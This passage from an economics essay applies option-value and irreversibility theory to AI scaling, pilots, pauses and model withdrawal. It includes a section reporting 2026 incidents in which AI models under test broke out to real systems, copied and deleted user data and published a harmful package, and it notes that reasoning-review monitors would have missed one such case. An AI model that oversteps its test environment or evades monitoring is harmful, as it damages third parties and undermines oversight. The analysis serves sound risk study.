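The graph is flat up to 20% and then slopes downwards, so it is concave. Therefore, any improvement in information, not just a higher detection rate, lowers the best first share or leaves it unchanged.

The same proof works when the second-period payoff v(x₂, θ) has diminishing returns, provided it depends on the final commitment x₂ and not separately on x. The slope is then the smaller of zero and E[v′(x, θ)], which is linear in the probabilities. Epstein applied this to a planner who paves farmland for highways, and Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, proved it for development in general. A laboratory would meet this condition if next year's danger depended only on how capable its systems were by then, and not on how much of the scaling it had done this year.

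Epstein also showed that news has no effect on the first commitment if it could not change the later choice. In the base case, the laboratory would want to retreat whether a warning meant a 30% chance of danger or a 90% chance, so research that only distinguishes between these two kinds of warning would not be a reason to shrink the next training run.

### When harm accumulates

Epstein's theorem is often inconclusive for a pollutant that builds up over time. *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of Epstein's conditions. Damage depends on total emissions, so early emissions affect later welfare even if nobody ever wants to remove them. Salanié and Treich report that when benefits and damages are quadratic in this model, learning raises first-period emissions.

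An example shows how this can happen. Suppose a laboratory scales by an amount a this year and b next year. Each amount brings a benefit equal to itself minus half its square. The harm is s/2 times the square of the total, a + b, and the severity s is either 0 or 2, with equal probability. If the laboratory will not learn s before choosing b, it does best to scale by one third in each year. If it will, it does best to scale by one half this year, and then next year by 1 if s is 0 or not at all if s is 2.

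Better information raises the first commitment from one third to one half, because a laboratory that will learn the severity can wait until next year and hold back only if the severity turns out to be high. Without that information, it has to limit the total harm in advance, partly by holding back this year.

Irreversibility plays no part in that result, because the laboratory never wants to undo what it did in the first year. If the severity is instead 0 or 4, it might:

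| What the laboratory can do | Best first-year amount |
|---|---|
| Learn nothing | 0.20 |
| Learn, and undo earlier scaling | 0.43 |
| Learn, but not undo | 0.33 |

Being unable to undo the first year's scaling lowers the best amount from 0.43 to 0.33, as intuition suggests. But 0.33 is still more than the 0.20 that is best without learning, so the irreversibility effect fails even though the irreversibility is real and makes the laboratory worse off. Neither half of the theorem applies in this version, because Jₓ is convex while the laboratory still wants to scale further but bends downwards at the point where the laboratory would like to undo some of its scaling.

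In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) thought it rather unlikely that anyone would want negative emissions to deal with climate change. They expected the usual problem to be that emitting too much now would force sharp cuts later. Similarly, a laboratory might get news that would make it want a smaller run next time, or news that would make it wish this run had never happened. Only the second kind of news makes the run's irreversibility a reason to shrink it.

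### Prudence and risk aversion

Gollier and colleagues asked when the prospect of scientific progress justifies earlier prevention, as supporters of the precautionary principle might hope. In their model, people consume a good that may turn out to be toxic. Any damage comes in the second period, when it reduces consumption in proportion to the amount of the good that has built up over both periods.

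The answer depends on two properties of the utility function v, which gives the welfare from each level of consumption. Primes denote successive derivatives:

- *Absolute risk aversion*, A = −v″/v′, measures how strongly someone dislikes a gamble.
- *Absolute prudence*, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly someone saves in response to a riskier future.

If the risk is small or has only two possible outcomes, better information lowers first-period consumption when prudence (P) exceeds twice absolute risk aversion (A), and raises it when P is less than 2A.

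The factor of two comes from two opposing effects of better information. Better information lets people choose their later consumption more efficiently, so they expect to be better off and have less reason to limit consumption today. The strength of this effect depends on A. But their later consumption will also depend more on what they learn, which makes the future riskier as seen from today. Prudent people respond by consuming less now, and how much less depends on P.

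*Relative risk aversion*, γ, is absolute risk aversion multiplied by consumption, c. If γ is constant, then A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c. The condition P > 2A becomes γ + 1 > 2γ, which is true only if γ is below 1.

| Relative risk aversion (γ) | Prudence × c | Twice risk aversion × c | Effect of better information on consumption today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | Lowers it |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | None |
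| 2 | 3 | 4 | Raises it |

These results assume that people can undo their earlier consumption. Gollier and colleagues also ran simulations with the same three values of γ, with and without an irreversibility constraint. The damage per unit was either 0.8 or 1.15, and the best signal raised the probability of one or the other from 50% to 70%. When γ was 0.5, going from a useless signal to the best one cut first-period consumption from 10 to 4 without the constraint and to less than 2 with it. When γ was 1, improving the signal had no effect until it was good enough for the constraint to bind, and then consumption fell. When γ was 2, consumption rose as the signal improved without the constraint, but with it, consumption fell at some points and rose at others.

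The condition is hard to meet. Gollier and colleagues report that estimates of relative risk aversion range from 0.1 to 100, and that explaining the high returns on shares would require a value of around 30. They also prove that there is no general answer outside one family of utility functions, because one can always find risks and signals that push in either direction.

For someone with a γ of 2, better information makes the first commitment somewhat larger, but that commitment may be very small with or without it, so the result does not imply that risk-averse people should take more risks with AI. The base case avoids the issue because its payoffs are already in units of welfare and add up. In practice, the condition would matter for a large training run if the harm reduced the same wealth that scaling creates, for example if society had to pay for the damage out of economic growth from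 AI.

### When reversal is possible at a price

The proof for the base case assumes that going back is impossible, which is equivalent to an infinite cost of going back. Salanié and Treich replaced this constraint with a cost that rises smoothly with the size of the change. With this smooth cost, the effect of learning depends on the third derivatives of the cost function even in a version of Arrow and Fisher's forest problem, and few people have any intuition about those derivatives. They conclude that "ambiguity is the rule".

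In the base case, a finite cost of undoing the first step can reverse the effect. Suppose the laboratory can undo its first share in the second period, at a cost of 100 for a full step and proportionally less for part of one. Its test catches every dangerous system but also flags one safe system in six. It therefore flags a quarter of all systems, and 40% of those are dangerous. After a flag, each unit of the first share costs the laboratory 100 on average, whether it undoes the step or carries on. The expected cost is therefore 25 per unit, while the first-period benefit never rises by more than 20 per unit, so the laboratory commits nothing.

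A perfect test flags only the dangerous tenth of systems, so the expected cost of reversal falls to 10 per unit and the best first share rises from zero to one half. Better information increases the commitment here because the laboratory no longer reverses course on safe systems. If reversal were impossible, the same improvement in information would raise the expected cost per unit from 25 to 40, because the laboratory could no longer limit its loss on the dangerous systems.

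Mäler also found that no general rule holds when restoring land costs a fixed amount per unit. He argued that a smooth cost would bring the irreversibility effect back everywhere, but his argument rests on a diagram, and Salanié and Treich's more general theorem contradicts it. For a laboratory that could withdraw a model at moderate cost, the prospect of better tests might therefore justify a larger first run.

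### How widely the effect holds

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that economists have become too pessimistic about the effect. They point out that Epstein's condition is sufficient but not necessary. When Jₓ is neither concave nor convex, a decision can fail the condition and still show the effect for the particular signal that somebody expects. But Epstein's theorem gives the opposite result if Jₓ is strictly convex, as in Gollier and colleagues' model without the constraint and with γ above 1.

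Narain and colleagues also propose a broader definition, which asks whether better information moves the first commitment closer to the most flexible choice, rather than whether it lowers the commitment. Their main example is a firm that buys capital now and hires workers after learning more about the price of its product, a case in which Epstein had found that learning could either raise or lower the best amount of capital. They measure flexibility by the range of output that the firm can still produce, and find that learning favours flexibility in both cases. If workers can easily replace machines, a small stock of capital leaves the wider range and learning lowers the amount the firm buys, whereas if they cannot, a large stock leaves the wider range and learning raises the amount.

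The effect holds under the new definition, but it doesn't always favour committing less. Suppose a laboratory has to fix the size of a model now and can adjust only its post-training later. If post-training is a poor substitute for size, the larger model might be the more flexible choice, and the effect would favour a bigger run. The advice also depends on how one measures flexibility. Salanié and Treich find that learning favours decisions that make later mistakes more damaging, because a better-informed decision-maker makes fewer of them. They suggest that such decisions look less flexible.

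Both sides agree that the effect can fail. Narain and colleagues accept two rather special cases in which it does. One is a numerical example by the economists Freixas and Laffont in which benefits rise and fall more than once as the commitment grows. A laboratory might face something similar if a medium-sized run were worth less than either a small or a large one, perhaps because a new ability appears only above a certain size.

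The second case is Epstein's model of someone who divides their wealth between three periods and will learn the return on later savings before deciding how much to keep saving. Saving more now keeps more options open. But if relative risk aversion is above 1, the prospect of learning makes this person save less, because they expect to manage their money better later and so can spend more today.

In Epstein's model, a single number determines both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. Narain and colleagues ran simulations that separated the two. The effect failed only when people were reluctant to shift consumption between periods, and it could then fail whether their risk aversion was high or low. For AI, much would then depend on whether benefits next year can make up for benefits missed this year. They may do so for users of a faster software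 tool, but not for a patient who needs a new drug now.

In *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2005) give a more intuitive sufficient condition, which is that the value of information increases with flexibility. In the base case, learning is worth 40q(1 − x) to a laboratory that has committed a share x, so each further commitment makes the information less valuable. In the example of accumulating harm with a severity of 0 or 2, the value of information rises with the first commitment, because a laboratory that has already scaled more gains more from knowing whether to stop.

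## What cannot be undone when AI is scaled

The laboratory in the base case has so far had no way to undo a scaling step, except in one example. Real steps vary in how easily they can be undone. A company can switch off a model within hours if it runs on the company's own servers, but it can't recall a file that other people have copied.

Let the *undo chance*, u, be the chance that the laboratory can reverse a dangerous step, once it has recognised the danger, before the large loss occurs. It is the opposite of the chance of being locked in that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman use in their work on regulating new technologies. Suppose again that the laboratory finds out for certain before the second period whether the system is dangerous, and that it finds out whether or not it has scaled. Scaling now is then worth:

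0.9 × 110 + 0.1 × [10 − 400(1 − u)] = 60 + 40u

Waiting is still worth 90, so it is better than scaling now only while u is below 0.75. If the laboratory were 90% sure it could reverse a dangerous step in time, scaling now would be worth 96.

The laboratory can undo only a danger it has noticed. With a detection rate of q, scaling now is worth 60 + 40qu and waiting is worth 50 + 40q, so waiting is better if q(1 − u) exceeds 0.25.

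| Detection rate (q) | Waiting is better if the undo chance is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 or less | never better |

Reversal may also cost something. If detection is perfect and each reversal costs 40, the limit of 0.75 rises to 0.83. If each reversal costs 100, scaling now is never better than waiting, even for a laboratory that is certain it can reverse the step.

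When a commitment is only partly irreversible, information still has some value to a decision-maker who has already committed. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, therefore measured option value as the value of information to a decision-maker who has kept the flexible choice minus its value to one who has given it up. With perfect detection, learning is worth 40 to a laboratory that has waited and 40u to one that has scaled. The difference, 40(1 − u), equals the delay cost of 10 when u is 0.75.

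Fisher and Hanemann also treated irreversible damage as damage that takes infinitely long to recover from, or at least longer than the planning horizon. Irreversibility is then a matter of degree, measured by recovery time. For AI, the important comparison is between how long a reversal takes and how quickly the harm arrives. A reversal that always comes in time to prevent half of the loss is worth as much, on average, as one that prevents all of it half of the time and none otherwise.

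### Training runs and internal use

A developer can stop a training run in minutes and delete the model, but it can't recover the computing time it has paid for, and its staff will still know how to build the system. If it saved copies of the model during training, it can resume the run later for much less than it would cost to start again.

Deleting a model doesn't reverse what it has already done. Several incidents in 2026 showed that a model can do damage outside the laboratory before release, while the developer is still testing it. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), three of the company's models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests that should have had no internet connection. One model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Another made a harmful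 software package public for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.

In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, and reported that in one of the cases a model had copied user data in bulk and deleted records. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported another incident in August.

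Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day its reviewers found the first signs of trouble. However, the earliest of the three incidents happened in April, and Anthropic informed the affected organisations only on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything. An organisation can change its passwords and may be able to restore deleted records from a backup, but it can't ensure that nobody keeps a copy of its data. The damage was small compared with the losses people fear from AI, but the chance of undoing it was low because nobody was looking for it.

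Better monitoring would help, though it may fail in the cases that matter most. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on records of the incidents, and those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the case of the harmful package, because the model's reasoning led them to treat it as a case with nothing real at stake.

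Internal use is harder to reverse than a training run because staff come to rely on the system. A company can withdraw the system in a day, but it would lose the work the system was doing. At OpenAI, agents supplied 3.1 workdays of effort for each human workday, so without them the research organisation would lose about three quarters of its effort by that measure. A company that also distrusted the system's earlier output would have to check or replace it, which could take months.

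### Hosted access: the June withdrawal

Most people use the leading AI models through servers that the developer controls, so the developer can cut off access centrally. Anthropic had to do this in June 2026, three days after it released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

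Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a national security review. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the withdrawal. The withdrawal was very fast and the return fairly fast.

Anthropic apologised to customers for the disruption the withdrawal caused and objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Some drawbacks outlasted the withdrawal. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the technique behind the government's concern more than 99% of the time, but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

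This is good evidence that a developer can switch off a hosted model, but weaker evidence that the chance of undoing hosted access is high. Customers had used these models for only three days and could go back to Anthropic's older ones. Withdrawing a model after three years, when businesses had reorganised around it, would be harder.

Withdrawing a model also doesn't remove an ability that other models share. The government had acted after learning of a report in which researchers got Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, show how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic found that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and a competitor's Kimi K2.7. If the ability had been dangerous, society would have remained exposed to it after 12 June. For the same reason, releasing Fable 5 had added little danger of this kind for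 a withdrawal to undo.

### Published weights

The weights of a model are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A developer that has published the weights can take the file down within minutes, but it can't delete the copies people have already made. It also can't force those people to install a filter like the one Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June, which works because requests to the model pass through systems the company controls. Once others have copies, the chance of undoing the release is close to zero. The same is true if somebody steals the weights.

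The danger may still shrink over time. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, for example, the software's owners may fix them, which would reduce the loss L without reversing the step.

A developer that intends to publish a model can offer hosted access first. The developer then gets some of the benefit and learns how people use the model while it can still withdraw access. Publishing immediately skips this stage, so even someone who favours publication has a reason to delay it.

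### Dependence across an economy

If many firms rely on AI, they can in principle stop using it, but stopping becomes slower and more expensive as they adapt to it. Fisher and Hanemann described a similar pattern in polluted lakes. When a town stops discharging sewage, the algae don't decline the same way they grew, because the nutrients are now in the algae and the sediment. Trout may never recover if another fish has taken their place. If the pollution stops before that happens, they may return, though perhaps only after many years.

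An economy that withdrew AI might not return to its earlier state. Experienced staff would have left, and younger ones might never have learned to do the work unaided. Nobody knows how long recovery would take, though it would presumably depend on the industry. A translation agency could probably rehire people sooner than a hospital could retrain its radiologists.

Firms can make withdrawal easier by designing systems that let them replace one AI model with another. This protects them if a single model proves dangerous, but not if all the leading models share the same fault.

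### Loss of human control

If people lost control of an AI system, they could by definition no longer switch it off, so the undo chance would be zero or nearly zero. None of the incidents in 2026 was of this kind. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned exercise or had tried to evade oversight. In one case, a research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. But when researchers re-ran parts of that episode, the model usually continued, so the stop may have been luck. When nobody is watching, the undo chance depends partly on what the system itself does.

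The undo chance, u, must also be estimated specifically for dangerous systems. Suppose a laboratory withdrew 99 of 100 models without difficulty, but the hundredth, the only dangerous one, was hard to withdraw because it had copied itself elsewhere. The laboratory's 99% record would be almost useless for estimating u. The June withdrawal is also limited evidence, because the model's reported fault turned out to be minor.

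### Sunk money

Economists also call an investment irreversible if the investor can't get the money back. Most option models of AI use the word in this sense. For instance, *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence* (Gries and Naudé, 2022) analyses how much time and money to invest in AI of general, human-like ability when progress comes in sudden jumps and setbacks. It concludes that such a project may be too expensive and slow for most private entrepreneurs.

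*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models AI companies choosing between a cheap, reversible "patch" and a costlier, less reversible "pivot", such as a new base model. Debt can distort the timing of pivots but hardly affects patches. The costs in this model fall on a company's owners and lenders, and they can be a poor guide to the harm done to others. Rebuilding a product around a new base model may be very expensive to reverse yet harm nobody else. Publishing a model's weights costs almost nothing, but nobody can reverse it.

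Sunk money can justify waiting even if AI poses no danger at all. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a paper by a venture investor, considers a firm that can install AI now, run a small pilot, or wait for a better model. Suppose installation costs 12, today's AI is worth 10 a year to the firm, and a system installed now would capture only a quarter of any later improvement. Over two years:

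| Value of next year's AI | Install now | Wait a year, then install |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.5 | 8 |
| 30 | 13 | 18 |

Faster progress makes AI more valuable to the firm, but it also gives the firm more reason to wait, because installing now would leave it stuck with an outdated system. If the installed system captured all of the improvement, the firm should install now whether progress was fast or slow.

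In the base case, sunk money matters much less than irreversible harm. Suppose scaling also costs 20, which the laboratory can never recover. A laboratory that waits and learns saves this money in the one case in ten in which it decides not to scale. This raises the advantage of waiting only from 30 to 32.

Sunk costs also affect decisions after the step. Suppose disappointing news reduces the value of running the system to 10. A laboratory that had waited would not spend 20 to build it, but one that had already built it would keep it running, since stopping wouldn't recover the 20. Early scaling can therefore leave society with systems that nobody would choose to build later, even though their owners are rational to keep running them.

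### Prevention can be irreversible too

Climate economists have long argued about a second irreversibility that works against the first. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) explains that a society that expects to learn more might cut emissions today to avoid permanent damage, or might put off buying pollution-control equipment that could turn out to be unnecessary.

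Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, calls the damage avoided by acting early a "sunk benefit". Ordinary cost-benefit analysis omits this benefit, which biases it against early action, but it also omits the value of delaying a policy whose costs are sunk, which biases it in favour of early action. Pindyck cites an earlier finding by Kolstad that faster learning lowers initial emissions if the cost of the policy is fully recoverable, but may raise or lower them if part of the cost is sunk.

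In Pindyck's own models, greater uncertainty always delays the policy. In one example, with a pollutant that never decays, society should adopt the policy at once if the pollutant's future level is predictable, however little of it there is. With moderate random variation, society should wait until the stock reaches 6.74 million tons, and with four times as much variation, until the stock reaches 16.21 million. Sims likewise reports in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that the economic irreversibility is often the larger of the two.

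Whether Pindyck's result implies that uncertainty favours letting AI developers continue depends on which choice is the large commitment. In his models, the policy commits society to a permanent reduction in pollution and all of its costs, while inaction only means polluting for a little longer. With AI, scaling is often the large commitment and waiting another month is the small one, in which case the same reasoning favours waiting. It would favour scaling if the only way to wait were something like a permanent treaty with an expensive inspection agency. Pindyck also concedes that treating all policy costs as sunk may be extreme.

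Some losses from waiting are irreversible even if the pause is short. If a better system would have led to a new drug, patients who die during the delay will never benefit from it. The 10 that the laboratory forgoes in the base case already represents losses of this kind. The base case leaves out the possibility that a pause never ends, perhaps because people come to defend a temporary rule or a research team breaks up.

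Suppose a pause may become permanent even after good news, leaving society with nothing. If the chance of this is one third, waiting is worth two thirds of 90, or 60, the same as scaling now. If the laboratory also had an even chance of undoing a dangerous step, scaling now would be worth 80, and waiting would be better only if the chance of a permanent pause were below one in nine. Someone who proposes a pause therefore has good reason to specify how it would end. The June restrictions ended within three weeks, but they covered only two models from one company, so they are weak evidence of how a general pause would end.

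### Would the argument have delayed the industrial revolution?

An obvious objection is that all large changes are irreversible. The industrial revolution had uncertain effects, people learned more about them later, and nobody could have reversed it. If those facts were enough to justify waiting, they would also have justified delaying nearly everything that made people richer and healthier.

Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, accepts that, because time passes, "any loss is, in a sense, irreversible", but distinguishes two narrower meanings. One is the loss of flexibility that somebody might later use, which is the concern of option value. The other is the loss of something unique, which might matter even if no further information ever arrives.

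The size of a change doesn't create option value by itself. If every payoff in the base case were a thousand times larger, including the cost of delay, the laboratory would face the same decision about whether the information was worth the delay.

The quasi-option value argument, properly applied, would not have justified a proposal in 1780 to delay steam power by ten years. The main long-run danger turned out to be climate change, and the first estimates of how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet came more than a century later. The detection rate would have been close to zero, because a ten-year delay would have revealed almost nothing about that danger, and ten years of progress would have been lost.

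This reply works, but it means that advocates of delaying AI must also say what research would finish in time, how likely it is to reveal a danger, and what decision it would change. "More time to think" is no better a reason now than it would have been in 1780. The reply also relies on hindsight, since people in 1780 couldn't have known which questions ten years of research would answer, and people today may misjudge this in either direction. It might still have been sensible to delay the industrial revolution and wait for the result of a cheap experiment, if one in 1780 could have revealed the danger to the climate.

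### Extinction and unknown probabilities

Human extinction would be irreversible in both of Sunstein's senses. Even a decision based on expected value alone requires comparing this loss with the benefits of AI. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop, given that AI may bring both faster growth and extinction.

How much extinction risk is worth accepting for the gains from AI depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With logarithmic utility (a relative risk aversion, γ, of 1), Jones finds that the gains can be worth a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2 or more, the acceptable risk in the models is much smaller.

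Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and brings a 1% chance of extinction in each year that people continue to develop it. Let c be consumption relative to today, give extinction a value of zero, and suppose a year of life today is worth six times a year's consumption.

- If γ is 1, utility is 6 + ln c. A further year of development adds 0.10 to utility and risks 1% of the total, so it is worthwhile until utility reaches 10. This takes 40 years. People who survive are then 55 times richer, but the chance of extinction along the way is about 33%.
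- If γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. It is best to stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4.4%.

In the second case, utility is 6 today and can't rise above 7, even with unlimited consumption. Nobody with these preferences would accept a one-off extinction risk of more than one in seven for the sake of consumption alone. But if AI greatly reduced mortality, even a cautious person might accept more risk, because the benefit would be in the same units as the loss.

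These calculations assume that people know the chance of extinction, but they don't. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know its size or likelihood, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. For catastrophic harm, he proposes a separate principle, that regulators should take special precautions against the worst outcomes.

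Buying an option requires some idea of what it is worth, but a rough idea may do. Let p be the probability of danger in the base case. As long as the laboratory would still scale after a test gave no warning, the advantage of waiting is:

400 × p × q × (1 − u) − 10

With perfect detection and no chance of undoing the step, waiting is better if the probability of danger, p, is above 2.5%. Someone who puts p at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% can therefore agree to wait. If the detection rate and the chance of undoing the step are both one half, the threshold rises to 10%, and an estimated range of 1% to 30% would not settle whether to wait.

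A regulator with no idea of the probability of danger might consider only the worst outcome of each choice. In the base case, this rule would forbid scaling whenever the laboratory couldn't rule out danger, because the worst outcome of scaling is −390 and the worst outcome of refusing is zero. But the second figure is zero only because the base case includes no danger during a delay. If a more capable system might have stopped a deadly pandemic, the regulator would have to compare two catastrophes and would need at least a rough estimate of how likely each one was.

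## Whether the information comes from waiting or from scaling

In the base case, the laboratory learns as much about the danger by waiting as it would by scaling. But some facts about a system may be discoverable only after somebody has built or used it, and the laboratory would not learn those facts by waiting.

Fisher and Hanemann named the two possibilities in their 1985 reply to Freeman. *Independent learning* is information that arrives with time or research, whether or not one scales. *Dependent learning* is information that only the scaling step produces. Arrow and Fisher's 1974 model assumed independent learning.

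Learning counts as independent when the research can go ahead without the development. Somebody usually still has to pay for the research, and it may cost more than the information is worth. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of the perennial corn of Jalisco, which botanists found through a deliberate search. Developing the land would have taught them nothing about the plant. Oil off the coast of California is closer to the opposite case, because a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to sell.

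If the laboratory can learn only by scaling, the base case favors scaling now over waiting. Scaling now is still worth 60, but waiting is worth only 50 because the laboratory learns nothing before the second period. The quasi-option value of waiting falls from 40 to zero. If the laboratory can't undo the step, the information from scaling is also worth nothing, because it arrives too late to act on. With a one-half chance of being able to undo the step, scaling now would be worth 80 and waiting would still be worth 50.

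### When a little development is enough

If people can learn about the effects of developing a wild area only by developing it, it is best to develop at least a small part now. Freeman made this point in 1984, as did the economists J. R. Miller and F. Lad, working separately. Attanasi and Montesano (2010) summarise the result in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*.

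Freeman assumed that even the smallest development reveals everything. The best choice is then either to develop the whole area at once or to develop the smallest plot possible. Suppose a laboratory can take a share x of the scaling step now, with benefits and harm both proportional to x. Under Freeman's assumption, a small share is worth 90 − 30x. A share of 1% is worth 89.7, almost as much as waiting for free and perfect information. Freeman's result is a reason not to leave an area completely undeveloped, but in this example it is also a reason to hold back 99% of the scaling step.

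Fisher and Hanemann accepted that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development, but replied that its practical importance depends on whether development really is the only source of the information and how much development the information requires. On the first question, they thought independent learning was often more relevant, because the main uncertainty was usually about environmental costs or the benefits of preservation. A plan to develop a forest might prompt somebody to study its plants, but the knowledge would come from the study rather than the development.

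On the second question, they argued that everything depends on how quickly the returns to further development diminish. In the base case, with a detection rate q that depends on the share x, the expected payoff is:

50 + 10x + 40q(1 − x)

| Detection rate after taking a share x | Best first share | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for any share above zero | As small as possible | Just under 90 |
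| √x (a tenth of the step catches about a third of dangerous systems) | 0.44 | 69.3 |
| x | 0.63 | 65.6 |
| 0 unless the laboratory takes the full step | 1 | 60 |

In this table, only scaling produces information. A laboratory that expected to learn nothing would take the whole step. In the first three rows, the prospect of dependent learning makes the laboratory commit less at first, because the information is useless once it has committed everything.

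In the abstract of their published reply, Fisher and Hanemann call the finding that quasi-option value is positive "surprisingly robust" to different assumptions about learning. For Freeman's case, they measure the value of the information to someone who has developed only the smallest plot. Attanasi and Montesano object that someone who expected no information would not choose that plot, because the best choice would be to develop everything or nothing.

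They propose a *testing value* instead, which is the extra payoff from the information that development produces beyond what independent research provides, when the decision-maker takes the best first step in each case. Suppose that taking a share x adds half of x to the detection rate that research provides. The testing value is then 1.25 if research catches no dangerous systems, 5 if it catches a quarter of them, and 1.25 again if it catches half. The pilot is most valuable when the laboratory would otherwise find it hardest to choose between scaling and waiting, so better research doesn't always make the pilot redundant.

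### A pilot with a tenth of the users

A laboratory that wants to learn from use might start with a pilot, such as offering a system to 10% of its customers. In the base case, this pilot brings a first-period benefit of 1. Suppose it also reveals for certain whether the system is dangerous. If the system is safe, the laboratory completes the step and gains 100.

The value of the pilot then depends on how much harm a dangerous system can do at a tenth of the scale. If harm is proportional to scale, the loss is 40 instead of 400, and the pilot is worth 1 + 90 − 4 = 87. If a dangerous system causes the full loss of 400 however few people use it, the pilot is worth 1 + 90 − 40 = 51.

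| Choice | Harm proportional to scale | Whole loss at any scale |
|---|---|---|
| Scale now | 60 | 60 |
| Run a 10% pilot, learn, then choose | 87 | 51 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then scale | 50 | 50 |
| Wait, learn everything from research, then choose | 90 | 90 |

The proportional pilot is nearly as good as perfect research, and it is better than waiting unless research would catch more than 92.5% of dangerous systems. The pilot that carries the entire risk is worse than scaling at once, because it yields only a tenth of the first-period benefit. A pilot with intermediate risk is better than scaling at once if it exposes the laboratory to less than 77.5% of the full loss.

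A pessimist may have even more reason to run a proportional pilot. If a dangerous system would cause a loss of 2,000, scaling now has an expected value of −100, so a laboratory that couldn't learn anything would not scale. A proportional pilot would still be worth 71, because nine times in ten it would show that the system was safe. If a dangerous system caused the whole loss even in a pilot, the pilot would be worth −109.

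Tewari makes the related point that piloting an AI system before installing it can teach a firm things about its own organisation that it would not learn by waiting. But a series of decisions is a true option only if, among other things, the possible loss is bounded.

Harm from faulty medical advice probably grows roughly with the number of patients who receive it, so a pilot limits the loss. Releasing a model's weights to only a tenth of the public would do very little to limit harm, because any recipient could copy the file. A small deployment would also do very little to limit harm from a system that might escape human control, since it could escape from a few customers' computers or from the laboratory's own.

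A training run is also harder to pilot than a release. A laboratory can train a smaller model first, but the danger may not appear at the smaller size. A proportional 10% pilot that detects a fraction q of dangerous systems is worth 51 + 36q, so the laboratory would do better to scale at once if q is less than a quarter.

### Learning without using the technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply independent learning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose quality grows faster, such as generative AI. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some of the sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back.

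Let μ be the probability that a disaster will ever happen. If there is to be one, it arrives at a rate of λ per year, whether or not anybody has adopted the technology. Each year without a disaster is therefore good news, and μ falls according to Bayes's rule:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In their numerical example, μ starts at 20% and λ is 0.05, which means an average wait of 20 years. μ falls to about 8.4% after 20 years without a disaster and to 3.3% after 40. Learning is slow because, if the technology is dangerous, a year of waiting has only about a 5% chance of revealing it. If a period in the base case lasted one year, waiting would have a quasi-option value of about 2 at that detection rate, against a delay cost of 10.

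Write Q_N and Q_O for the quality of the new and old technologies, g_N and g_O for their growth rates, and ρ for the discount rate. For a given sector, α measures how well the new technology suits it, d is the yearly damage after a disaster per unit of Q_N, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back, the equivalent of 1 − u. It is best for the sector to adopt when:

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

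The left side is the gain from using the new technology this year. On the right, μλη is the chance per year that a disaster occurs and traps the sector. The terms in brackets are what the sector then loses, which is all the future output of the old technology plus the continuing damage from the new one, minus what the new one still produces.

In the example with slower growth, the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. The discount rate is 4%, α is 1 and η is one half. The two technologies start out equally good. After 30 years without a disaster, the new one is about 20% better, so a sector would gain 0.20 of its old output per year by switching. The expected loss is 0.18 if the damage ratio d is 2, so the sector should switch, but 0.29 if d is 3, so it should wait.

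Each sector switches completely once it meets this condition, but sectors meet it at different times, so adoption across the economy is gradual. As μ falls and the quality gap grows, the sectors where the technology would do least harm meet it first. If all sectors switched at once and a disaster followed, about half would be unable to switch back.

Acemoglu and Lensman let d range evenly from 1 to 5 and compare two growth rates for the new technology. They report that full adoption takes about 40 years with slower growth and almost 60 with faster growth. Solving their formula gives the dates in between:

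| Growth of the new technology | First sectors adopt | Half have adopted | All have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 |
| 3.8% a year | Year 9 | Year 48 | Year 59 |

In the slower case, the first half of the sectors takes 17 years to switch and the second half takes 8. The harm worth risking rises with 1/μ, so it grows quickly as μ approaches zero, even though people learn less and less in absolute terms.

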